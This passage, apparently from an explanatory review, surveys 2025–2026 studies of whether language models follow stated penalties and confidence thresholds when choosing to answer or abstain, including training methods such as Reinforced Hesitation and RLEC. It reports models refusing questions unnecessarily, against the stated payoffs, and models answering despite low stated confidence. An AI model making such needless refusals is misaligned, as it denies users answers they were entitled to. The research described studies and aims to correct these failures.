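Wu and colleagues suspect that the models have each of the skills but fail to combine them. They first tried a single prompt that listed the three steps in order. On GPQA at a penalty of 8, the average score was −3.43, hardly better than with a prompt that only stated the payoffs. They then split the work into three calls. The model answered the question without seeing the payoffs, then rated its confidence in that answer, and finally used that confidence and the payoffs to decide whether to answer.

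With separate calls, the models calculated an expected value more often. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to check each response for this calculation. At a penalty of 8 on GPQA, the average share of responses that included it rose from 9 per cent with the single prompt to 50 per cent with separate ones. GPT-4o went from 2 per cent to 98, while GPT-4o mini reached only 10 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 16. In one response without a calculation, the model was 95 per cent confident but argued that the possible loss of 8 points outweighed the gain. At that confidence, answering would have gained 0.95 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.55 points on average. Skipping the calculation can therefore lead to unnecessary refusals as well as bad answers.

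Even with separate prompts, all six models scored below zero on GPQA at penalties of 4 and 8. GPT-4o's results suggest that overconfidence was the cause. It scored better at the harsher penalty, with −0.05 at a penalty of 8 and −1.12 at a penalty of 4. That can't happen to a calibrated test-taker that follows the threshold rule, because raising the penalty never increases the score of any given set of answers. GPT-4o probably rated its confidence in many answers between 0.80 and 0.89, which was high enough to answer at the lower penalty but not at the higher one. It got only about half of the GPQA questions right, so such ratings would have been far too high.

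GPT-4o calculated expected values in nearly all of its responses, which leaves poor estimates as its main remaining failure. In a further test, confidence ratings were more accurate when the second prompt included only the letter of the chosen option than when it also included the model's reasoning. The more accurate ratings gave better final scores in 10 of 12 comparisons on MMLU, which supports this reading, although most of the gains were small.

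Separate prompts also made some models too cautious. Refusing a four-option question is always a mistake at a threshold of 0.20 or 0.11, because a random guess has a 0.25 chance of being right. Yet GPT-4o mini refused enough GPQA questions to cut its score at the 0.20 threshold from 0.25 to 0.12. The researchers sensibly recommend that developers not offer a refusal option when the penalty is that mild, though this would be unnecessary if models followed the stated payoffs.

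The researchers also tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, on GPQA at the two high penalties. The extra reasoning made these models better at answering the questions but not at deciding when to skip one. At a penalty of 8, stating the payoffs changed o3-mini's score from −1.69 to −1.74 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.68 to −1.41. Separate prompts raised the scores to −0.52 and −0.23, respectively.

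### Penalties up to 100

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, November 2025) tested penalties of up to 100, whereas the other 2025 tests stopped at 8. It gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, questions from GPQA, MedQA and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The prompt stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100, allowed the model to abstain, and told it to maximise its expected score. These penalties imply confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.83, 0.96 and 0.99.

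The models typically abstained on less than 1 per cent of the questions while getting more than 10 per cent wrong. Neither figure changed much as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. Consider a model that answers everything and is right 90 per cent of the time:

| Penalty | Threshold | Average score per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.96 | −1.6 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −9.1 |

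A flat abstention rate can be correct at the first two penalties, because a model that is usually right on easy questions should answer nearly all of them at a threshold of 0.5 or even 0.83. At penalties of 25 and 100, however, such a model would do better to abstain on every question.

Models designed to reason at length had no special advantage, and some became less accurate as the penalty rose. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards only correct answers, and conclude that an instruction in the prompt can't override the habit this training creates. They may be right, but an abstention rate alone can't show whether a model failed to apply the penalty or overestimated its chance of being correct. A model that wrongly put that chance at 99.5 per cent for every answer would never abstain, even if it followed the rule perfectly.

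### Comparing decisions with stated confidence

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this possibility in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026) by asking ten models for a confidence as well as a decision. The models included GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompts stated penalties of up to 100. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and Humanity's Last Exam. For GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers used 128 questions at each penalty.

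They then applied the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence and compared the result with the model's actual choice to answer or abstain. For example, a model that answers with a stated confidence of 70 per cent under a penalty of 10 has not followed the rule, because its confidence is below the threshold.

The table gives some results averaged over penalties of 10 and above, where the threshold is at least 0.91. Scores are average points divided by 1 + c, so a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the threshold, and one that abstains on everything scores 0.

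| Model and questions | Average stated confidence | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Decisions that fit the rule | Score from its own decisions | Score if the rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, GPQA | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.5% | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini, GPQA | 0.86 | 0.09 | 16% | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 0.95 | 0.07 | 42% | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 mini, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.67 | 0.58 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
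| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.89 | 0.50 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 nano, GSM8K | 0.81 | 0.16 | 2% | 0.005 | 0.002 |

GPT-5 nano on GPQA is the clearest case. Its stated confidence was fairly accurate and usually well below the threshold, so under the rule it should have abstained on almost every question, but it answered nearly all of them. Poor estimates can't explain most of the resulting loss, because applying the rule to the same estimates gave a score of zero.

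On Humanity's Last Exam, poor confidence estimates were a second problem. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 0.89 and differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points. Applying the rule still raised all ten models' scores, including Gemini 3 Flash's, which rose from −0.52 to −0.17. But every score stayed below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

The GPQA scores also need careful interpretation, because even a perfect model can score no more than 0.09 on this scale when the threshold is above 0.91. The rule brought the models' scores to about zero mostly by making them abstain and so avoid losses.

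Wang and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between what models know and what they do. They point out that the models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is appropriate because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. The models should have answered fewer questions, but they went on answering nearly everything. At penalties of 5 or less, their decisions mostly fitted the rule, but only because answering nearly everything is often the right choice when the threshold is low.

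Changing the prompt's wording barely affected how often models abstained or the share of decisions that fitted the rule. The original prompt asked each model to "provide your best answer", which might have discouraged abstaining, so the researchers also tried a version that told models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough.

Another objection is that a model's stated confidence may not reflect its real estimate. Wang and colleagues accept this limitation, and GPT-5 nano's results on GSM8K illustrate it. The model stated an average confidence of 0.81 on questions it nearly always got right. By answering everything, it scored slightly higher than the rule did, so its behaviour matched its accuracy better than its stated confidence did.

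The design separates the confidence estimate from the two steps that follow, working out the threshold and acting on it, but it can't separate those steps from each other. The prompt gave the penalty but not the threshold, so a model that couldn't turn a penalty of 10 into a threshold of 0.91 would behave the same as one that could but answered anyway. The pure gamble suggests that much older models could compare gains with losses when that was the whole task. Together, the results suggest that models fail to use the comparison while answering a question, but this isn't conclusive because the two experiments tested different models.

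### Credit for abstaining and the size of the number

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested a prompt meant to make models abstain on the right questions. The prompt asks for the model's confidence, states the payoffs and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. One part of the experiment varied only the payoffs, so it can show whether their size matters or just their presence.

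The test used the 14,267 questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost either 1 point or nothing. An "I don't know" earned nothing in one version and between 0.2 and 0.8 points in the others. The general payoff formula gives the confidence threshold for each version. For example, with a credit of 0.4 for "I don't know" and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, the threshold is (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.7.

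The table shows each model's coverage when the prompt asked for a confidence and stated the payoffs but left out the five principles.

| Credit for "I don't know" | Threshold if an error loses 1 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini | Threshold if an error loses 0 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0.5 | 84.8% | 67.8% | 0 | 87.8% | 69.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% | 62.2% | 0.2 | 76.7% | 61.3% |
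| 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% | 62.1% | 0.4 | 76.4% | 64.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% | 62.0% | 0.6 | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 61.2% | 0.8 | 73.7% | 61.4% |

GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini both reacted much more to being offered a credit for abstaining than to the size of the credit. With a loss of 1 per error, a credit of 0.2 lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage by 16 percentage points, although it raised the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.6. Increasing the credit to 0.8 raised the threshold to 0.9 but lowered coverage by only 4 more points. The same increase lowered GPT-4o mini's coverage by 1 point.

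The table also contains some reversals. GPT-5 mini should have answered more questions at the lower threshold, but it answered 77 per cent when the threshold was 0.2 and the prompt offered a credit, and 85 per cent when the threshold was 0.5 and the prompt offered none. Its results also differed between two schemes with the same threshold of 0.8. It answered 68 per cent when errors lost a point, and 74 per cent when errors lost nothing but the credit was larger.

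Both models abstained even when the threshold was 0 and a guess could only help. This is partly because every version of the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, whatever the payoffs. A model could follow that instruction and ignore the points.

Results were similar with more extreme payoffs. With a credit of 0.4 for "I don't know", raising the penalty from 1 to 100 lifts the threshold from 0.7 to above 0.99, but 42 per cent of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong in both cases. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a correct answer only 1, the model should never have answered, yet it still gave about two-thirds of the correct answers it was capable of giving.

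Changes in wording that don't change the best decisions had effects as large as real changes in the threshold. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't affect the threshold, but it lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 69 to 64 per cent, about as much as raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 did. Adding the five principles at a credit of 0.4 lowered coverage from 69 to 56 per cent, and then removing the request for a confidence from that longer prompt lowered it to 25 per cent. The principles also affected Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B more than the payoffs did.

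Zong and colleagues wanted models to choose better when to abstain, and succeeded. After each "I don't know", the model had to give its best guess, which shows what it would have answered. At a credit of 0.4, GPT-5 mini withheld 48 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. Adding the principles raised these figures to 64 and 19 per cent. The model could therefore tell its weaker answers from its stronger ones, at least roughly.

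GPT-5 mini still didn't follow the payoffs. With a credit of 0.8 for abstaining, it should have answered only when its confidence was above 90 per cent, but just 60 per cent of its answers were right. It averaged about 0.41 points per question, when abstaining every time would have earned 0.8. Some of that loss comes from misjudged confidence and some from answering when its confidence was below the threshold, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

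The researchers ran GPT-5 mini at its minimal reasoning setting, which left it little room to work out an expected score, so the results may not apply at higher settings. There is also some doubt about which version they tested, because their appendix gives GPT-5.5 as the access route for the model they call GPT-5 mini. This doubt doesn't affect the results for GPT-4o mini, which reacted even less to the penalty.

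### The direction of the response and its size

These results are compatible with the *Nature* finding that models abstain more at higher thresholds, as GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA show. With a one-point penalty for errors, it left 31 per cent of questions unanswered at a threshold of 0.6 and 35 per cent at 0.9. The change was in the right direction but far too small. If a model's confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it should leave 60 per cent of questions unanswered at the first threshold and 90 per cent at the second. Real confidence isn't spread so evenly, but that can't easily explain a rise of 4 points instead of 30.

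The four *Nature* models also responded too little, as their negative scores at high penalties show. Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found a more serious failure, in which abstaining hardly increased at all, but neither group found that models abstain less as the penalty rises. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the effect. The evidence on its direction is weaker only for small changes in the payoffs, where differences in wording can hide or reverse the effect.

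The *Nature* prompt may have drawn a larger response because it stated the threshold itself, while the prompts in the other studies gave only points. If models are bad at converting points into a threshold while answering a question, the *Nature* wording helps by removing that step. However, Moon's results for smaller open models show that stating the threshold isn't enough by itself.

The *Nature* wording also offered credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to a credit but hardly at all to a penalty of 100, which could explain why the experiments with penalties alone found so little change. However, Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance in a small test of penalties, and the larger models in their experiment may respond to both credits and penalties.

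The questions differed as well. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, and a model that can't recall a name or a date may have a clear sign that it is guessing. On a maths problem, a model reaches an answer that looks finished even if one step was wrong. Strong models also have little reason to abstain on school-level maths unless the penalty is very high. Easy questions can't be the whole explanation, though, because models also rarely abstained on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which are hard.

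Kalai and colleagues also tested larger, more expensive models (GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) than Wang and colleagues did (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). To find out which difference matters, a researcher could run the same models on the same questions and change one feature of the prompt at a time. Asking the models to state their confidence as well would show whether the remaining errors come from overconfidence, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, or from answering despite doubt.

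The consistency check raised the four *Nature* models' scores at both high penalties, even though the prompt had already told them when to abstain. Their answers therefore contained usable evidence of uncertainty that they hadn't acted on. The check can't show whether the models failed to detect the uncertainty or detected it and answered anyway.

Typing a penalty into the prompt is not a reliable way to get a particular threshold. An accountant who wrote that an error would lose 19 points, which implies a threshold of 0.95, might get slightly more caution, or none. Asking for a confidence with each answer and having software hide answers below 0.95 would work better, because software applies the threshold every time. This approach still depends on the accuracy of the model's confidence estimates. On GPQA it would have prevented heavy losses for GPT-5 nano, but on Humanity's Last Exam it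 would have let through many wrong answers that the models had given high confidence.

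## Training a model to follow a threshold

Software that hides low-confidence answers doesn't change the model's own decisions. A developer can try to change them by including the penalty in training, which works fairly well for one penalty at a time. Training a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states has been much harder. Two teams largely failed before He et al., mostly from ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, reported a clear success in October 2026.

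### How a reward teaches a threshold

All three teams use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the developer collects questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and has the model write several responses to each. A program checks the final answers and gives each response a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the better-rewarded responses more likely. An "I don't know" earns the same 0 as an error, so the reward gives no incentive to abstain, as with number-right scoring for students.

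A common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores responses to the same prompt relative to each other. It samples a group of responses, often eight, and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from their average, to get the response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If six of eight responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

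A developer can teach a model caution by giving correct answers a reward of 1, abstentions 0 and errors −c. Training should then favour answering only when the model's chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), so each penalty pushes the model towards a single threshold. TruthRL, for example, sets the penalty at 1, which implies a threshold of 0.5, so a user who needs a threshold of 0.9 would need a different model.

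### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues accept this limit and train a family of models, using a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They started with logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out which people on an island always tell the truth and which always lie. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles under wrong-answer penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

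The copy with no penalty answered every puzzle and got about 84 per cent right. The copy with a penalty of 1 abstained on about a fifth of the puzzles and was right about 95 per cent of the time when it answered. The copy with a penalty of 10 abstained on about 40 per cent and was right more than 99 per cent of the time when it answered. The copies with a penalty abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones.

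The model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle. This was a training failure, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.56 points per puzzle when errors lose 20, while always abstaining averages 0. A likely cause is that when all eight responses abstain, they get identical rewards, so no response has a positive advantage and training does not push the model back towards answering. The penalty-10 model nearly failed the same way, abstaining on about 90 per cent of the puzzles partway through training before it recovered.

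A second experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

| Training penalty | Threshold | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Accuracy among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
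| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Every model's accuracy is above its threshold, but that is weak evidence that the models follow their thresholds, since even the model trained with no penalty is above a threshold of 0.83. The problems that the models trained with a penalty skipped are better evidence. The penalty-0 model got only 34 per cent right on the 154 problems that the penalty-1 model mostly skipped, and 75 per cent right on the 878 that the penalty-10 model mostly skipped. Both figures are below the matching thresholds, so skipping those problems was the better choice on average.

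On MATH, models trained with similar penalties scored nearly the same. When a wrong answer lost 2 points, the model trained with a penalty of 1 scored slightly higher than the one trained with a penalty of 2. The model trained with the same penalty used in the test won by a wide margin only when that penalty was 10, scoring 0.39 against 0.28 for the next best. Mohamadi and colleagues chose each model's final version by its score on the same problems used for the reported results, so the reported scores may be slightly too high.

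When knowledge questions are harder, a model has far fewer answers above the threshold. On a set of medical exam questions, a 1.7B model trained with no penalty was right half the time. Trained with a penalty of 5, it answered 7 per cent of the questions and got 87 per cent of those right. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on more than 99 per cent, which is reasonable because it may have almost no answers above the threshold of 0.91.

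### Passing questions from one model to the next

Mohamadi and colleagues also use the abstentions to combine their models. A question goes first to the penalty-10 model. If that model abstains, the question passes to the penalty-5 model, and so on down to the penalty-0 model, which almost always answers. On the puzzles, this cascade got 88 per cent right using an average of 2.2 queries per question, compared with 84 per cent for the penalty-0 model alone.

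They also asked the penalty-1 model again whenever it abstained. A model's responses vary between attempts, so it sometimes finds a solution later. With up to 64 attempts per puzzle, the model's share of right answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent, and its errors stayed below 8 per cent.

The gains were smaller on MATH. The cascade got 90.0 per cent right with 1.6 queries per question, slightly below the 91.1 per cent from asking the penalty-0 model 16 times and taking the most common answer.

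A cascade that runs to the end answers nearly every question, so it suits a user with a threshold near 0. At a penalty of 10, the first MATH model alone averages 0.35 points per question. Adding the penalty-5 model lowers the average to 0.29, and running the whole cascade lowers it to −0.10. A cautious user therefore does better to stop after the first model. A developer who wants to serve many thresholds still has to keep several models.

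### Can one model serve every threshold?

Mohamadi and colleagues argue for keeping the family of models because a single model has limited capacity. They say it can't be the best possible model for every attitude to risk, so it has to commit to the attitude it was trained under.

The need for a separate model for each penalty seems doubtful under the threshold rule, because a model that knows its confidence only has to compare it with a different number each time. Mohamadi and colleagues concede in an appendix that calibrated confidence and a threshold lead to the same ideal decisions as their own models. Their better argument is that confidence also depends on effort. A model that faces a heavy penalty has more reason to keep checking its work, while one that faces none can guess early. Different penalties might then require different ways of solving problems as well as different thresholds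 for abstaining, but that doesn't show that one model can't learn both ways.

They also trained one model on MATH with a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 stated in each prompt. Changing the stated penalty moved the model's abstention rate by only about 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. The model behaved much like one trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five.

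If a model ignores the number in the prompt, its average reward is its share of right answers minus 3.6 times its share of wrong ones. It can do fairly well by learning the threshold for 3.6, which is 0.78, and applying it to every prompt. To do better, it has to learn that the number in the prompt matters.

### Explicit Risk Thresholding

Wu and colleagues, who trained a model to report its confidence, had run into the same difficulty. They call their attempt Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each maths problem, they drew a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and put it in the prompt, using the wording from Kalai and colleagues' preprint. The rewards matched the points stated in the prompt, so a wrong answer scored −t/(1 − t). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO for 60 steps and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of hard problems from an American mathematics contest.

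The model's error and abstention rates barely changed with the threshold. It abstained too often even at a threshold of 0, where it should have answered everything, and often got fewer problems right than a model trained in the ordinary way. It made fewer errors as training went on, but the ratio of right to wrong answers didn't improve at higher thresholds. Wu and colleagues thought the random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn one coherent strategy.

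They therefore dropped the stated threshold and looked for a confidence estimate that software could later compare with any threshold. They got one from the model, which they trained to report its confidence under the squared-error reward. They got another from the critic, a second network that some training algorithms use to predict the reward a response will earn. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a good prediction of the reward estimates the chance that the answer is right.

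The table shows results on 100 very hard maths problems. The third column gives the probability that a right answer receives a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column gives the typical gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy if it answers everything | Right answers rated above wrong ones | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
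| Qwen3-4B before this training | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Trained on right and wrong only | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Trained to report its confidence | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Critic's prediction | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

The 4B model was far weaker than GPT-5 at maths but better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. So the small model had the information it needed to follow a threshold, and the failure was in getting it to act on the one it was given. Some of this skill carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions, although the training contained only maths. On these questions, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which is still very large. The critic's predictions transferred less well, with a gap of 0.67.

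### How GRPO erases the penalty

He and colleagues blame GRPO rather than the random thresholds. They say that dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size in most groups.

Suppose a group contains only two different rewards, a higher one H and a lower one L, and that a fraction ρ of the responses earned H. The average is ρH + (1 − ρ)L, so the better responses lie (1 − ρ)(H − L) above it and the worse ones ρ(H − L) below it. The standard deviation is (H − L)√(ρ(1 − ρ)). When GRPO divides by it, H − L cancels and the advantages are

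better responses: √((1 − ρ)/ρ)
worse responses: −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the penalty cancels out when a group contains only abstentions and errors. Suppose two of eight responses abstain and six are wrong. An abstention scores 0, while an error scores −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at 0.9. At both thresholds, each abstention gets an advantage of 1.73 and each error gets −0.58. If GRPO only subtracted the average, each abstention would get 0.75 at the lower threshold and 6.75 at the higher one.

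The smallest possible group shows what the model learns as a result. Let it hold one abstention and one answer, and let the answer be right with probability q. After the division, the better of the two responses always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The answer's average advantage is then

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

This is positive whenever q is above 0.5, whatever the prompt says. Without the division, the answer gets 1/2 when it is right and −c/2 when it is wrong, which averages

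[q − c(1 − q)]/2

That is positive exactly when q > c/(1 + c), which restores the correct threshold. The problem doesn't show up with a penalty of 1, because the correct threshold is then 0.5 anyway.

The size of the penalty can still affect training after the division if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If four responses are right, two are wrong and two abstain, each abstention has an advantage of −0.30 at a threshold of 0.5, which discourages abstaining, and 0.42 at a threshold of 0.9, which encourages it. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Groups in which every response earned the same reward came to predominate, and they give the model nothing to learn from. Sampling 16 responses instead of eight doubled the computation needed to generate them and still didn't make Explicit Risk Thresholding work.

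This explanation doesn't cover every failure. The one model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on stated penalties used Dr. GRPO, a variant that already omits the division, yet it still responded weakly. Its training may have been too short. It ran for 150 steps, while He and colleagues trained for nearly 600, and their model began to distinguish thresholds clearly only about halfway through. The two teams also used different data and rewards, so training length is only a guess at the cause.

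### Keeping large penalties under control

Dropping the division can also make training erratic. The penalty for an error is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so a few groups with high thresholds can overwhelm what the model learns from the others. Multiplying every reward by the same constant wouldn't help, since the high-threshold groups would dominate just as much.

He and colleagues instead multiply the three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number they choose. A right answer then earns (1 − t)^b, an error −t(1 − t)^(b − 1) and an abstention 0. The expected reward for answering is

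(1 − t)^(b − 1) × (q − t)

The factor in front is positive for every t below 1, so answering still has a positive expected reward exactly when q is above t. Changing b affects only how strongly each threshold influences training.

| Threshold | Right / wrong, b = 0 | Right / wrong, b = 0.5 | Right / wrong, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 / −0.11 | 0.95 / −0.11 | 0.90 / −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 0.50 / −0.50 |
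| 0.9 | 1 / −9 | 0.32 / −2.85 | 0.10 / −0.90 |

With b = 0, these are the original rewards. With b = 1, no error loses more than 1 point, but the training signal is weaker. When the threshold is 0.9, a model that answers at a confidence of 0.5 loses 4 points on average with b = 0 and only 0.4 with b = 1. He and colleagues therefore raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the signal is strong while the model is learning to tell thresholds apart and weaker later. They call the whole method Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets (RLEC).

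The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 reading questions. Each reading question came with several paragraphs, but for some questions they had removed the paragraphs that contained the answer. One prompt in ten had a threshold of 0, and the rest had a random threshold of up to 0.9. In each prompt, they told the model to answer only if it was at least that confident, and didn't mention points.

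### What the trained model does

He and colleagues tested the model on eight benchmarks covering maths, science and factual knowledge. As the stated threshold went from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. Training with their version of Explicit Risk Thresholding produced a model whose behaviour hardly changed with the threshold, even though they trained it for much longer than the original 60 steps. The models trained with TruthRL and with ordinary training on right and wrong answers didn't adjust to the threshold either.

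RLEC also responded to small changes in the threshold. On AIME problems, the researchers raised it by 0.01 at a time and sampled 1,024 responses at each setting. Abstentions rose steadily, and wrong answers decreased much faster than right ones. The trend continued up to 0.95, although the model was never trained with a threshold above 0.9. Accuracy on these problems generally met the target.

On average across the eight benchmarks, the 4B model's accuracy fell short of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, only 81 per cent of its answers were right. He and colleagues measure the shortfall at each of ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, counting it as 0 where accuracy meets or exceeds the threshold, and then average the ten values. The worst possible average is 0.45. The 4B model had no shortfall on GSM8K's school-level maths problems, but its average shortfall was 0.26 on AA-Omniscience and 0.38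 on SimpleQA Verified.

The shortfall measure treats a model that answers nothing as having an accuracy of 0, so it could make a suitably cautious model look bad. A second measure avoids this problem by giving 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for an error and 0 for an abstention, which are RLEC's own rewards with b = 1. The model averaged −0.05 on AA-Omniscience and −0.11 on SimpleQA Verified, so abstaining on everything would have scored higher. It was still much more cautious than a model that answers everything. Only 5 per cent of its SimpleQA Verified answers were right, so answering every question would have scored about −0.40.

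A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better on most benchmarks but not on SimpleQA Verified, where its shortfall was 0.37 and its score was −0.13. This may be partly because the training data contained maths problems and questions about supplied paragraphs, but no questions that the model had to answer purely from memory. He and colleagues say that the gaps are largest on difficult knowledge questions, and that changing the type of question can weaken a model's compliance.

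### Comparison with reported confidence

The main alternative to training a model to follow a threshold is to have the model report its confidence and let software apply the threshold. He and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues therefore both compared their methods with Damani and colleagues' RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), which trains a model to report its confidence under the squared-error reward. Both groups kept the RLCR answers whose reported confidence reached the threshold and replaced the rest with abstentions.

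These are the results for RLEC, with equal weight for each of the eight benchmarks. A lower shortfall and a higher score are better.

| Size and method | Accuracy if it answers everything | Average shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary training | 47.1% | 0.151 | 0.072 |
| 4B, RLCR | 46.4% | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| 4B, RLEC | 46.6% | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| 30B, ordinary training | 52.3% | 0.130 | 0.088 |
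| 30B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.092 | 0.146 |
| 30B, RLEC | 52.4% | 0.083 | 0.188 |

Neither method made the models noticeably worse at answering. RLEC stayed closer to the requested accuracy at both sizes, but its score was lower than RLCR's at 4B and higher at 30B. At the same coverage, the 30B models had similar error rates, so the two methods seem about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. But RLEC can abstain more when the threshold is high. The RLCR model reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.91 and 0.99 give the same result.

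Reinforced Hesitation also beat RLCR on MATH, except when wrong answers carried no penalty. At a penalty of 10, its specialist model answered 62.9 per cent of questions right and 2.8 per cent wrong, compared with 42.7 and 2.6 per cent for RLCR. The difference in score is 18.6 points per hundred questions, but this is magnified by a scale on which each error loses 10 points. On the scale that He and colleagues use, it is about 1.7 points. The RLCR model gave many of its right answers a confidence below 0.91, so they were withheld when the threshold was high.

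These two comparisons slightly favour training the decision directly, but in both, the team was testing its own method against a rival it had trained itself.

### Which parts of RLEC matter

When He and colleagues restored the division by the standard deviation in RLEC, the model abstained at nearly the same rate at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. This is good evidence for their explanation. It also suggests that random thresholds are not too noisy to learn from, because the thresholds were just as random with and without the division. Removing the division made no consistent difference to how many questions a model could answer.

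The evidence for raising b during training is weaker. The table compares fixed values of b with the schedule on the 4B model.

| Value of b | Did the model learn to tell thresholds apart? | Accuracy if it answers everything | Average shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | Early, but with large swings | 45.7% | 0.096 | 0.161 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Only late in training | 45.8% | 0.094 | 0.165 |
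| Fixed at 1 | Hardly at all | 46.6% | 0.109 | 0.136 |
| Rising from 0 to 1 | Around the middle of training | 46.6% | 0.114 | 0.153 |

Fixed values of 0 and 0.5 did better than the schedule on both the shortfall and the score. The schedule was more accurate by less than 1 point, mostly because of the AIME problems. He and colleagues chose the schedule because they put the most weight on preserving the model's ability to answer, and because it separated the thresholds earlier and more steadily than a fixed 0.5. They trained only one model per setting, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

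The model in the b = 1 row hardly distinguished between thresholds, yet it scored 0.136, up from 0.072 with ordinary training. That is about four-fifths of the improvement RLEC made in reaching 0.153. A model can gain most of the points simply by learning to abstain on some questions. The abstention rates at different thresholds are therefore better evidence than the average score that RLEC follows the prompt.

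### Larger models, longer answers and other wordings

The 30B model is much smaller than the systems sold by companies such as OpenAI and Google, and He and colleagues did not test the method on a frontier model. The method still seems to work when the model is more capable. When they let the 30B model write up to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) instead of 4,000, it solved 39 per cent of the AIME problems, up from 27 per cent. It also abstained less on maths at high thresholds, as a better solver should, and its abstention rates stayed in the right order.

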